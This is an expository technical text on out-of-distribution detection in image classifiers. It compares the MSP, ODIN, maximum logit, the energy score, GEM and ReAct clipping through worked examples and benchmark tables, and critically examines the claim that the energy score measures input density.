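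This exception also suggests how much each part contributes, since only the temperature has an effect when $\varepsilon$ is zero. On cropped TinyImageNet, the temperature accounts for most of the improvement (from 34.7% to 6.6%) and the input change for the small remainder. On cropped LSUN, the input change made the result worse, with 13.8% under the settings tuned on other datasets against 8.1% without it. For noise and CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1, so the entire drop from 95.4% to 0.2% came from the input change.

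### Choosing the settings without unfamiliar inputs

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for OOD examples. They fixed $T$ at 1000 and chose the $\varepsilon$ that gave familiar validation images the highest total score after the change. They reasoned that a step which greatly raises the scores of familiar images should raise those of unfamiliar images less. This is plausible, but the procedure doesn't check how much the scores of unfamiliar images rise.

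They also replaced the fixed temperature with one that the network learns to set for each input. Their starting point was that a softmax probability assumes the input belongs to a known class. By the rules of probability,

$$p(\text{class} \mid \text{known}, x) = \frac{p(\text{class and known} \mid x)}{p(\text{known} \mid x)}$$

An unfamiliar input might have a 0.1 chance of being in-distribution and a 0.09 chance of being both in-distribution and a cat. The softmax probability for cat would then be 0.09 divided by 0.1, or 0.9. To recover the 0.09, Hsu and colleagues built each logit as a fraction, $z_i = h_i(x)/g(x)$. The numerator measures how well the input matches class $i$, and the denominator is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its penultimate activations. The score is the largest $h_i(x)$, without dividing by $g(x)$.

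The training data doesn't label any inputs as unknown, so the network isn't guaranteed to learn this split. The method still worked well on the usual benchmarks. The table shows FPR95 for DenseNets. The tuned ODIN figures are for the same network design but come from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD data | ODIN, no OOD data | Generalized ODIN |
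|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

Without OOD data, ordinary ODIN lost most of its advantage over the MSP on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than the tuned version against SVHN but better against TinyImageNet. Generalized ODIN had the lowest error in every row, but the developer has to train the classifier with the new output layer, so it is no longer a post-hoc method. This training also lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 77.0% to 75.9% for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

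Hsu and colleagues then tested which kind of shift these methods detect. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, which shows the same classes in several styles. For quick drawings of the same classes, the AUROC rose from 79% with the MSP to 96% with untuned ODIN and 97% with Generalized ODIN. For photographs of new classes, it fell from 75% to 70% with both methods. Much of the gain on the usual benchmarks may therefore come from differences in how the pictures look rather than from the new objects in them. In later tests of many scores under the same conditions, ODIN often ranks below the plain MSP, as in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) with both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

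## What information is lost when logits become probabilities?

The softmax discards exactly one thing, the overall level of the logits. Suppose every logit rises by the same amount $c$. The probability of class $i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The factor $e^c$ cancels, so the probability does not change. The probabilities still determine the differences between logits, because the logarithm of $p_i/p_j$ is $z_i - z_j$. In the running example, subtracting 5 from each logit of the clear cat (9, 2, 1) gives the logits of the striped cloth (4, −3, −4). Both inputs therefore have the same probabilities, and any score computed from those probabilities is the same for both.

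A detector can avoid the problem by skipping the softmax and using the largest logit as the score. Papers call this score the maximum logit, MaxLogit or MLS.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear cat (familiar) | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 9 |
| B, striped cloth (unfamiliar) | 4, −3, −4 | 0.999 | 4 |
| C, curled-up cat (familiar) | 8, 7.8, 1 | 0.55 | 8 |

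The MSP ranks the curled-up cat last, whereas the maximum logit ranks the cloth last, so any maximum-logit threshold between 4 and 8 accepts both cats and rejects the cloth. The cloth falls below the clear cat because the maximum logit includes the level of the logits. The curled-up cat moves up because its "dog" logit of 7.8 lowers the MSP but doesn't affect the maximum logit. Experiments on real networks suggest that ignoring other high logits often matters more than recovering the level.

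### Many similar classes

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) proposed the maximum logit as a score because similar classes can lower the MSP. Many ImageNet classes look alike, so a classifier may spread its probability over several of them even when the picture is clear. If five dog breeds each get a logit of 12 and all other classes are far below, the MSP is only 0.2, even though the picture plainly shows a dog and only the breed is uncertain. The maximum logit is still 12.

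They compared the two scores on networks trained on ImageNet-1K and on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. The unfamiliar inputs included computer-generated blobs and Rademacher noise, in which each pixel value is randomly set to one of two extremes. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 93% | 96% |
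| Places365 | Rademacher noise | 89% | 93% |
| Places365 | Blobs | 72% | 98% |
| Places365 | Textures | 65% | 79% |
| Places365 | New kinds of scene | 61% | 64% |
| Places365 | *Mean* | 76.0% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-1K | Rademacher noise | 89% | 98% |
| ImageNet-1K | Blobs | 80% | 79% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 80% | 87% |
| ImageNet-1K | LSUN scenes | 75% | 77% |
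| ImageNet-1K | Places365 scenes | 79% | 83% |
| ImageNet-1K | *Mean* | 85.2% | 87.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the average rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%. This fits the explanation, since most of the dataset's ten classes are easy to tell apart.

The gain of almost ten points on Places365 is less impressive when broken down. Blobs account for more than half of it, and for new kinds of scene the AUROC rose by only three points. Blobs were also the one exception on ImageNet, where the maximum logit did slightly worse. (The main results table of the 2019 paper instead shows a fall from 89% to 79% for Rademacher noise, but that line combines two rows of the full results.)

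A later version of *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2022) tested networks with thousands of classes on pictures of over a thousand species from the wildlife website iNaturalist, none of which belonged to a training class. Using the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability raised a convolutional network's mean AUROC over ten groups of species from 54.6% to 63.2%. For amphibians it rose from 40.1% to 48.3%, still slightly worse than chance. The maximum logit helped with this many classes, but neither score was good enough to rely on.

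### Pictures with several labels

The MSP fits poorly when a picture can have several correct labels. A photograph in COCO or PASCAL VOC, two standard datasets of everyday scenes, may show a person, a dog and a bicycle. A network for such data usually applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each logit separately, which gives each class its own probability of being present. These probabilities don't have to add up to one, but softmax probabilities do. If the three objects each had a logit of 8, none could get a softmax probability above one third, so the MSP would be lower than if the picture showed only one of them with the same logit.

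Hendrycks and colleagues used 20 other classes as unfamiliar inputs, including dolphins, croissants and sunflowers. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 90.3% on COCO and 90.9% on PASCAL VOC. Applying a softmax to the same logits and taking the maximum softmax probability (MSP) lowered the COCO AUROC to 70.7%.

The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so the largest sigmoid probability ranks inputs exactly as the maximum logit does, apart from rounding. The loss of useful information therefore comes from softmax's division by a sum over all classes. Averaging all the logits worked badly, with an AUROC of 55.5% on COCO and 47.9% on PASCAL VOC, so in these networks a high logit for at least one class is a better sign that an input is familiar than a high average.

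### Unfamiliar objects on the road

In segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, so a detector can flag one object in an otherwise familiar scene. Hendrycks and colleagues built two driving datasets to test this. StreetHazards uses a driving simulator to place 250 foreign objects, such as kangaroos and grandfather clocks, in street scenes. The simulator renders each object together with the scene, because the wrong lighting on a pasted object would make it too easy to detect. BDD-Anomaly uses real photographs and excludes all pictures of motorcycles, trains and bicycles from training.

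The maximum logit raised the AUROC from 87.7% to 89.3% on StreetHazards and from 87.7% to 92.6% on BDD-Anomaly. These tests define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of familiar pixels that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. It fell from 24.5% to 14.0% on BDD-Anomaly and from 33.7% to 26.5% on StreetHazards, which is still too high to be of much use for driving.

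Many of the false alarms occur where two familiar classes meet. At the edge between road and pavement, both classes may have a logit of 8, which gives an MSP of about 0.5 while the maximum logit remains 8. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that one class's logit falls as the other's rises, so the maximum logit need not drop at the boundary. In their images, the maximum logit produced fewer false alarms at edges than the MSP, though still many.

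### What the level of the logits reflects

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it does not directly constrain the level of the logits. The level can still carry information because each logit, apart from the bias, is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the activation vector, and the cosine of the angle between them.

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the weight vectors as equally long because training makes their lengths nearly identical. If the biases are also ignored, the maximum logit is proportional to the length of the activation vector (the feature norm) times the largest cosine between that vector and a weight vector. The length measures how strongly the network responds to the input, and the cosine measures how well the response matches the predicted class.

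The MSP also depends on the length, but less so when the top two logits are close. If the activations for the curled-up cat doubled, its logits would become 16, 15.6 and 2. The maximum logit would double, while the MSP would rise only from 0.55 to 0.60.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, argue that the maximum logit works because it reflects the length of the activation vector. They found that familiar inputs produced longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, both on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of bird photographs. They also compared scores on CIFAR-10 networks, using inputs from other datasets and classes withheld from training. The average AUROC was 88.6% for ODIN, 91.6% for the MSP, 92.5% for the maximum logit and 92.6% for the energy score, which is similar to the maximum logit but uses all the logits.

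In their larger tests, based on ImageNet and the bird photographs, the maximum logit's advantage over the MSP almost disappeared for new classes, with an average AUROC of 80.74% against 80.68%. The advantage was larger under covariate shift, at 77.9% against 75.5%. Most of that gain came from artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, for which the AUROC rose from 80.5% to 86.7%, though some developers would not want a detector to flag such pictures.

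Zhang and Xiang reach a different conclusion about the length. They used the length and the largest cosine as separate scores on CIFAR-100 networks and averaged each score's AUROC over six OOD datasets. They trained one network with ordinary cross-entropy loss and another with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

| Score | Cross-entropy loss | Focal loss |
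|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.2% | 82.1% |
| Maximum logit | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| Largest cosine alone | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| Length alone | 56.9% | 43.9% |

With ordinary training, the length of the activation vector was barely better than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and multiplying the cosine by it made detection slightly worse. With focal loss, unfamiliar inputs tended to have longer activation vectors than familiar ones, the opposite of the expected pattern, and the MSP detected them better than the maximum logit did.

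Zhang and Xiang suggest that the MSP does worse than the maximum logit under ordinary training because the softmax removes much of the information about length. Their own figures make this doubtful, since the largest cosine contains no information about length yet beats the MSP by more than five points. Unlike the MSP, neither the largest cosine nor the maximum logit drops when another class scores almost as high.

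A method that uses only probabilities can also perform as well as the maximum logit. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged the softmax outputs for each predicted class to make a template of how the probability is usually spread, then scored new inputs by how closely they matched a template. An image of a familiar dog can then still look typical when its probability is split among several breeds. This method, KL matching, had a mean AUROC of 88.7% on ImageNet-1K, against 87.2% for the maximum logit, and both reached 85.8% on Places365. KL matching does not use the level of the logits, so this performance does not require it. The maximum logit is simpler, though, because it needs no extra data to build templates.

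There is a mathematical reason why the level may add little. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks spread their weight vectors roughly evenly. If the spread is perfectly even, the vectors cancel when added together, so the logits of every input add up to zero (again leaving out the biases). The maximum logit is then

$$z_{\max} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gap between the largest logit and the others. In such a network the gaps determine the level, and the maximum logit gives the same ranking as ODIN's very high temperature. The clear cat and the striped cloth, which have equal gaps at different levels, could not both occur. Real networks only approximate this arrangement, so their levels can still vary somewhat, but the example exaggerates how much information the softmax destroys. The MSP's larger weakness may be that it gives so much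 weight to the closest rivals.

### When the size of a logit misleads

The reliability of the length depends on how the network was trained. Wang and colleagues also trained networks with mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. On inputs from other datasets, the MSP then had a higher average AUROC (87.8%) than the maximum logit (86.6%) or the energy score (83.5%). They suggest that blended labels teach the network to divide its confidence between two classes, which lowers the largest response. Other methods, such as the one in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), normalise the logits during training.

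A detector can reduce or remove the length's influence without retraining. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) keeps only the cosine and replaces each class's weight vector with the average activation vector of that class. Zhang and Xiang instead add the length and the cosine as separate terms, with an adjustable weight. On CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC from 81.0% to 82.3% but slightly worsened the FPR95, from 73.1% to 74.0%.

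Logits can also run higher for some classes than for others. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, found this in a network that segments street scenes. An unexpected object that the network labels "road" could get a higher maximum logit than a real train, so no single threshold worked for both classes. Their correction compares each pixel with the usual values for its predicted class:

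$$S = \frac{z_{\max} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the maximum logit over training pixels that the network assigned to class $c$. Suppose the road class has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, while the train class has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. A dog pixel misclassified as road, with a maximum logit of 8, scores higher than a typical train pixel at 6. After standardising, the dog pixel scores −2 and the train pixel scores 0.

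On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a set of photographs with real obstacles on roads, standardising raised the AUROC from 92.0% to 96.5% and lowered the FPR95, the share of familiar pixels flagged, from 38.1% to 15.5%. It added less than a millisecond to a running time of about 60 milliseconds. Jung and colleagues then replaced the scores near class boundaries with those of neighbouring pixels and smoothed the result, which lowered the FPR95 to 14.5%. The same two steps made the unstandardised maximum logit perform worse, because they mix scores from classes with different scales. Smoothing can also erase very small obstacles.

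False alarms at this rate make the segmentation much worse. Jung and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions on ordinary street scenes, first without a detector and then with a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar pixels. The overlap fell from 80.3% to 26.2% with the maximum logit and to 19.2% with the MSP, because so many ordinary pixels lost their correct labels. With the full corrected method, it fell to 68.7%.

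In *Energy-Aware NECO*, Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026) combine the size of the logits with the direction of the activations. On road scenes, they report an AUROC of 81.7% for the energy score alone, 82.8% for a score based on direction and 85.4% for a weighted sum of the two. They argue that some unfamiliar objects produce unusual logits even though their activations point in familiar directions, while others differ from familiar objects mainly in direction.

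## Does the energy score measure how probable an input is?

The maximum logit uses a single class, while the energy score uses all of them. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced the energy score to replace the MSP without retraining or tuning. They also argued that it ranks inputs by probability, which would give it a firmer basis than the other scores. The score has proved useful, but their argument about probability has a gap because ordinary training does not determine the quantity the score is supposed to measure.

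### From logits to energy

The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits:

$$S(x) = \log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The sum in brackets is the denominator of the softmax. The name "energy" comes from physics, where a system spends more time in states of low energy. Liu and colleagues define the energy as $-S$, so that familiar inputs have low energy. They then flip the sign before setting a threshold, which gives the formula above, where a higher score means a more familiar input.

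| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear cat (familiar) | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 9 | 9.00 |
| B, striped cloth (unfamiliar) | 4, −3, −4 | 0.999 | 4 | 4.00 |
| C, curled-up cat (familiar) | 8, 7.8, 1 | 0.55 | 8 | 8.60 |

The energy score is never far from the maximum logit. The sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K$ times that term, so

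$$z_{\max} \le S(x) \le z_{\max} + \log K$$

The energy score and the largest logit differ by at most about 1.1 with three classes and about 6.9 with a thousand. The difference is largest when all the logits are equal.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the predicted class gives an exact link to the MSP:

$$\log \text{MSP} = z_{\max} - S(x)$$

For the curled-up cat, this is 8 − 8.60 = −0.60, and $e^{-0.60}$ is 0.55. Liu and colleagues use the identity to explain why the MSP is worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier, the MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house number from SVHN, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

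The identity also shows how ambiguity affects the energy score. It can be rearranged as $S = z_{\max} - \log \text{MSP}$, where the term $-\log \text{MSP}$ grows as the classifier becomes less certain. For the picture with five dog breeds at a logit of 12, the energy score is 13.6, whereas a single breed at 12 would give 12.0. Classes with logits close to the maximum therefore lower the MSP and raise the energy score, but leave the maximum logit unchanged.

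Which of these scores works best depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared all three on three image networks. The MSP did best on a ResNet-50d, the energy score on a MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer.

### The 2020 results

Liu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six sets of unfamiliar images. iSUN is another collection of scenes.

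| Unfamiliar inputs | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0% | 33.7% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 52.2% | 27.6% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| *Mean* | 51.0% | 33.0% | 90.9% | 91.9% |

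The energy score lowered mean FPR95 by 18 points, the headline result, but raised mean AUROC by only one point. On Textures and SVHN, it had a better FPR95 than softmax confidence but a worse AUROC.

Both can be true because the FPR95 describes a single threshold, while the AUROC covers all of them. 100% minus the AUROC is the share of OOD inputs accepted, averaged over every possible acceptance rate for ID inputs. For Textures, this average was 11.5% with the MSP and 14.8% with the energy score. Since the energy score accepted fewer textures at the 95% threshold, it must have accepted more at stricter thresholds. Some textures evidently had higher energy scores than many CIFAR-10 images.

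An invented case with 20 familiar pictures and 10 textures shows how much the FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. Suppose the MSP ranks 18 of the familiar pictures above every texture, but ranks the other two, which are ambiguous like the curled-up cat, below six of the textures. Accepting 19 of the 20 pictures then means accepting those six textures, so the FPR95 is 60%. The familiar picture scores higher in 188 of the 200 pairs, so the AUROC is 94%. Suppose the energy score instead ranks all 20 familiar pictures above nine of the textures, but ranks the tenth texture above everything. The FPR95 falls to 10%, which is better, but the AUROC falls to 90%, which is worse. The FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar inputs, which under the MSP are often the ambiguous ones.

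The two measures agreed more closely on CIFAR-100, where the FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6% and the AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. ODIN came close to the energy score on both datasets, with an FPR95 of 35.7% on CIFAR-10 and 74.6% on CIFAR-100, but it requires choosing two settings.

The energy score can take a temperature too, in the form $T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$. Liu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1000 and found that higher ones made detection worse, the reverse of the usual finding for ODIN. The algebra suggests why. When $T$ is much larger than the logits, the score is approximately

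$$T \log K + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the same for every input, so at a very high temperature the energy score ranks inputs by their average logit. If the network's class weight vectors sum to nearly zero, that average hardly varies between inputs. ODIN's score instead approaches the gap between the largest logit and the average, which remains informative.

### The claim about density

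For images, "how probable" means probability density, which is high where inputs from a distribution cluster and low where they are rare. On this view, an ideal detector would flag inputs where the training distribution has low density.

Liu and colleagues connect the energy score to density through the Gibbs distribution, a formula from physics that turns energies into probabilities:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{S(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{S(x')}\,dx'$$

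The partition function $Z$ is an integral over all possible inputs that makes the density integrate to one. It is infeasible to compute for images. However, $\log p(x) = S(x) - \log Z$, and $Z$ is the same for every input, so $\log Z$ doesn't affect how a detector ranks inputs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the energy score is aligned with the density of the inputs, and that the MSP is not, because $\log \text{MSP}$ contains the extra term $z_{\max}$.

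Later papers repeat the conclusion. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) calls the energy score "provably aligned" with the density, and *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as directly related to an input's probability.

The algebra is correct, but the formula constructs the density $p(x)$ from the score, and nothing in the derivation makes it the density of the training images. The same formula works for almost any score. If $S$ were the average brightness of a picture, $e^{S}/Z$ would be a density that favours bright pictures, and brightness would be perfectly aligned with the logarithm of that density. The energy score therefore measures how probable an input is only if training makes the constructed density resemble the density of the training images.

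### What the training loss leaves open

The cross-entropy loss for an input whose correct class is $y$ is

$$-\log p_y = S(x) - z_y$$

The energy score appears in the loss, which gives some initial support to the claim that it measures how probable an input is. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i$ for a wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.2 and 0.1 for two other classes. If a small training step could adjust the logits directly, it would change them in the proportions +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. To first order, the energy score changes by the sum of each probability times its logit's change. That sum is 0.21 − 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.16 in the same units, so the step raises the energy score of this training picture.

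A density also has to be low where there are no training images, and the loss contains no term for such places. Even on the training images, it constrains only differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged, because the softmax ignores a common shift. The energy score, however, becomes

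$$\log \sum_i e^{z_i + g(x)} = S(x) + g(x)$$

So for any classifier and any ordering of inputs, there is another classifier with the same probabilities, loss and accuracy whose energy scores rank the inputs in that order. If $g$ were 10 for the striped cloth and 0 for the cats, the cloth would have the highest energy score of the three, at 14.

*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives an example in which the true density is known. (Li also co-wrote the 2020 energy paper.) The classes are equally common, and each has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. Two sets of logits produce exactly the correct class probabilities. The first uses squared distances from the class means, and its energy score equals the log density plus a constant. The second is linear in the input, which is the form an output layer computes.

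For one-dimensional inputs with class means 2 and −2 and variance 1, the first set is $-\frac{1}{2}(x-2)^2$ and $-\frac{1}{2}(x+2)^2$, and the second is $2x-2$ and $-2x-2$.

| Input $x$ | True density | MSP | Energy, first logits | Energy, second logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, between the classes | 0.054 | 0.50 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2, centre of a class | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 6, far from both | 0.00007 | 1.00 | −8.00 | 10.00 |

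The two energy scores differ by $x^2/2$, which depends on the input but cancels in the softmax. With the linear logits, the least probable of the three inputs has the highest energy score, so neither the energy score nor the MSP flags it.

Srinivas and Fleuret looked for the same problem in real networks, reading each class's logit as a log density for that class. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100, adding random noise to real images raised this implied density on average, as if the noisy images were more typical than the clean ones. They then trained other versions of the network with extra loss terms that improved or worsened the implied density. To compare the versions, they altered random inputs until the logit for a chosen class was high, then tested whether a separate classifier could recognise the results. It recognised 59% of those from the ordinary network, 80% from a network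 trained to have small gradients, and 16% from one trained to have a bad implied density. The three networks classified real images about equally well, with accuracies of 78.0%, 76.6% and 74.9%, so good classification is weak evidence of a good density.

### What architecture and optimisation add

One defence of the energy score is that training does not pick $g$ at random. The network's design limits which functions it can compute, and the optimisation algorithm makes some solutions more likely than others. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm, may implicitly keep gradients small and so improve the implied density, but they leave this open.

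The training of the output layer partly determines any shift shared by all the logits. The update to each class's weight vector is proportional to the activation vector times that class's logit gradient. These logit gradients sum to zero across classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the weight vectors. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero, and does the same to the sum of the biases if the penalty includes them. The average logit then ends up near zero for every input, so the logits can't all shift by an arbitrary amount.

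This does settle the energy score, but without any reference to density. Since $\log p_i = z_i - S$, averaging over the classes when the logits average zero gives

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log p_i$$

In such a network, the energy score depends only on the softmax probabilities. It is high when the classifier gives most classes a tiny probability. This is a reasonable sign that the input is familiar, for the same reason that the large average gaps used by ODIN are. But two inputs with the same class probabilities get the same score, even if one is much rarer than the other.

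Logits can still have persistent offsets between classes, and *TriScore* tries to remove them. It averages each class's logit over familiar calibration images and subtracts these averages from a new input's logits before computing the energy. On its standard ImageNet tests, this correction alone lowered the AUROC from 81.8% to 81.3%. It also could not remove an arbitrary $g(x)$, because it subtracts the same numbers from every input's logits.

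### Training the density directly

Another reply is to change the loss. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) introduced the joint energy-based model, or JEM, which uses the same network and the same formula for density but trains both parts. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) writes the objective as

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification objective. The second removes the freedom to add $g(x)$, because raising the energy score everywhere also raises $Z$. The second term's gradient raises the energy score of real training images and lowers it for images drawn from the model's own density. To get these images, the original method stores earlier samples and moves them towards higher energy scores in about 20 noisy steps per update.

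*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) reports that the images sampled during training are often poor enough to make training unstable and force frequent restarts. Liu and colleagues cite the same difficulty as a reason to use an ordinary classifier instead. This avoids the sampling but also removes the training term that would have fitted the energy score to the data distribution.

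A comparison by Liu and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, suggests that the energy score does not work by measuring density. If it did, a network trained for density should detect unfamiliar inputs better, but the density-trained network did not do better in this comparison.

| Score | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
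| JEM, MSP | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 91% | 87% | 78% |

The density from the Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) detected out-of-distribution inputs less well than the same model's maximum softmax probability (MSP) on all three datasets. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) found that, on most datasets, energy-based models trained to estimate density had no inherent advantage over other density estimators.

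### Whether density is the right target

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer a reason for these poor results. Imagine a detector that has to tell familiar images from uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely. If $p(x)$ is the true density of familiar images, the best possible detector ranks inputs by

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \lambda}$$

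where $\lambda$ is a positive constant that depends on how common the noise is. This expression rises with $p(x)$, so it gives exactly the same ranking as the density itself. Ranking by density is thus equivalent to asking whether an input is a familiar image or noise, which may have little to do with telling one kind of photograph from another.

Their experiments fit this account. PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the density of images, separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise perfectly. Its AUROC was 53% against CIFAR-100 and only 7% against SVHN, so it gave the SVHN image a higher density than the CIFAR-10 image in about 93% of pairs. These densities are estimates, and the true density might separate the datasets better. But the energy score of the ordinary classifier in the 2020 experiments reached an AUROC of 91% against SVHN, so its success is unlikely to come from approximating a density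 of this kind.

The density of the penultimate activations may be more useful than the density of the pixels. Morteza and Li's GEM score assumes that the activations of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. It estimates their centres and shape from the training data, then replaces each logit in the energy formula with minus half the squared distance to that class's centre, adjusted for the shape. If the assumptions hold and the classes are equally common, GEM ranks inputs exactly by the density of their activations.

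On CIFAR-100, GEM lowered the mean FPR95 from the energy score's 73.6% to 57.0% and raised the AUROC from 79.6% to 82.7%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 91.9% to 93.2%, but the FPR95 worsened from 33.0% to 37.2%. The benefit depends on the dataset, and unlike the energy score, GEM needs training data.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier to give low energy scores to a large collection of auxiliary outlier images, which cut the mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal result of this training is an energy score that increases linearly with the probability that an input came from the familiar data rather than the outlier collection. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy score but not the class probabilities, so training can set the score without affecting them. After this training,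 the energy score does estimate a probability, but that probability depends on which outliers the developer chose.

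## Why does clipping, pruning or rescaling activations help?

Several post-hoc methods alter the penultimate activations or the last layer's weights, then usually compute the energy score from the new logits. On the ImageNet tests common between 2021 and 2023, these changes cut the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted by a ResNet-50 from 58% to 20%. Researchers disagree about why the methods work, and the gains depend heavily on the type of network.

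Capping activations can help when an unfamiliar input produces one very large activation. For example, suppose a network has a single class whose weights are all 1 and whose bias is zero, so the energy score is the sum of the activations. A familiar input with activations (2, 2, 2) scores 6, and an unfamiliar one with activations (0.2, 0.2, 7) scores 7.4. If the detector caps every activation at 2.5, the familiar input still scores 6 but the unfamiliar one scores 2.9, so the familiar input now scores higher.

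### Capping the largest activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, introduced this cap. Each activation $h_j$ becomes

$$\bar{h}_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

and the network computes its logits as $W\bar{h} + b$. The same cap $c$ applies to every activation. The usual choice is the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data, which means that 90% of them fall below it.

The idea of clipping activations came from plotting the average value of each penultimate activation in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages were nearly the same across all activations for ImageNet images, but they varied widely for unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, and a few were very high. Three other OOD datasets gave similar patterns.

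A cap takes more away from a distribution with a long upper tail. If activations follow a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and negative values become zero, the cap lowers the average activation by

$$\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - (c-\mu)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the reduction is 0.04 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.20 for a standard deviation of 1. Sun and colleagues model unfamiliar activations as both more spread out and skewed towards high values. With a moderate skew in their model, the reduction at a standard deviation of 1 rises to 0.48.

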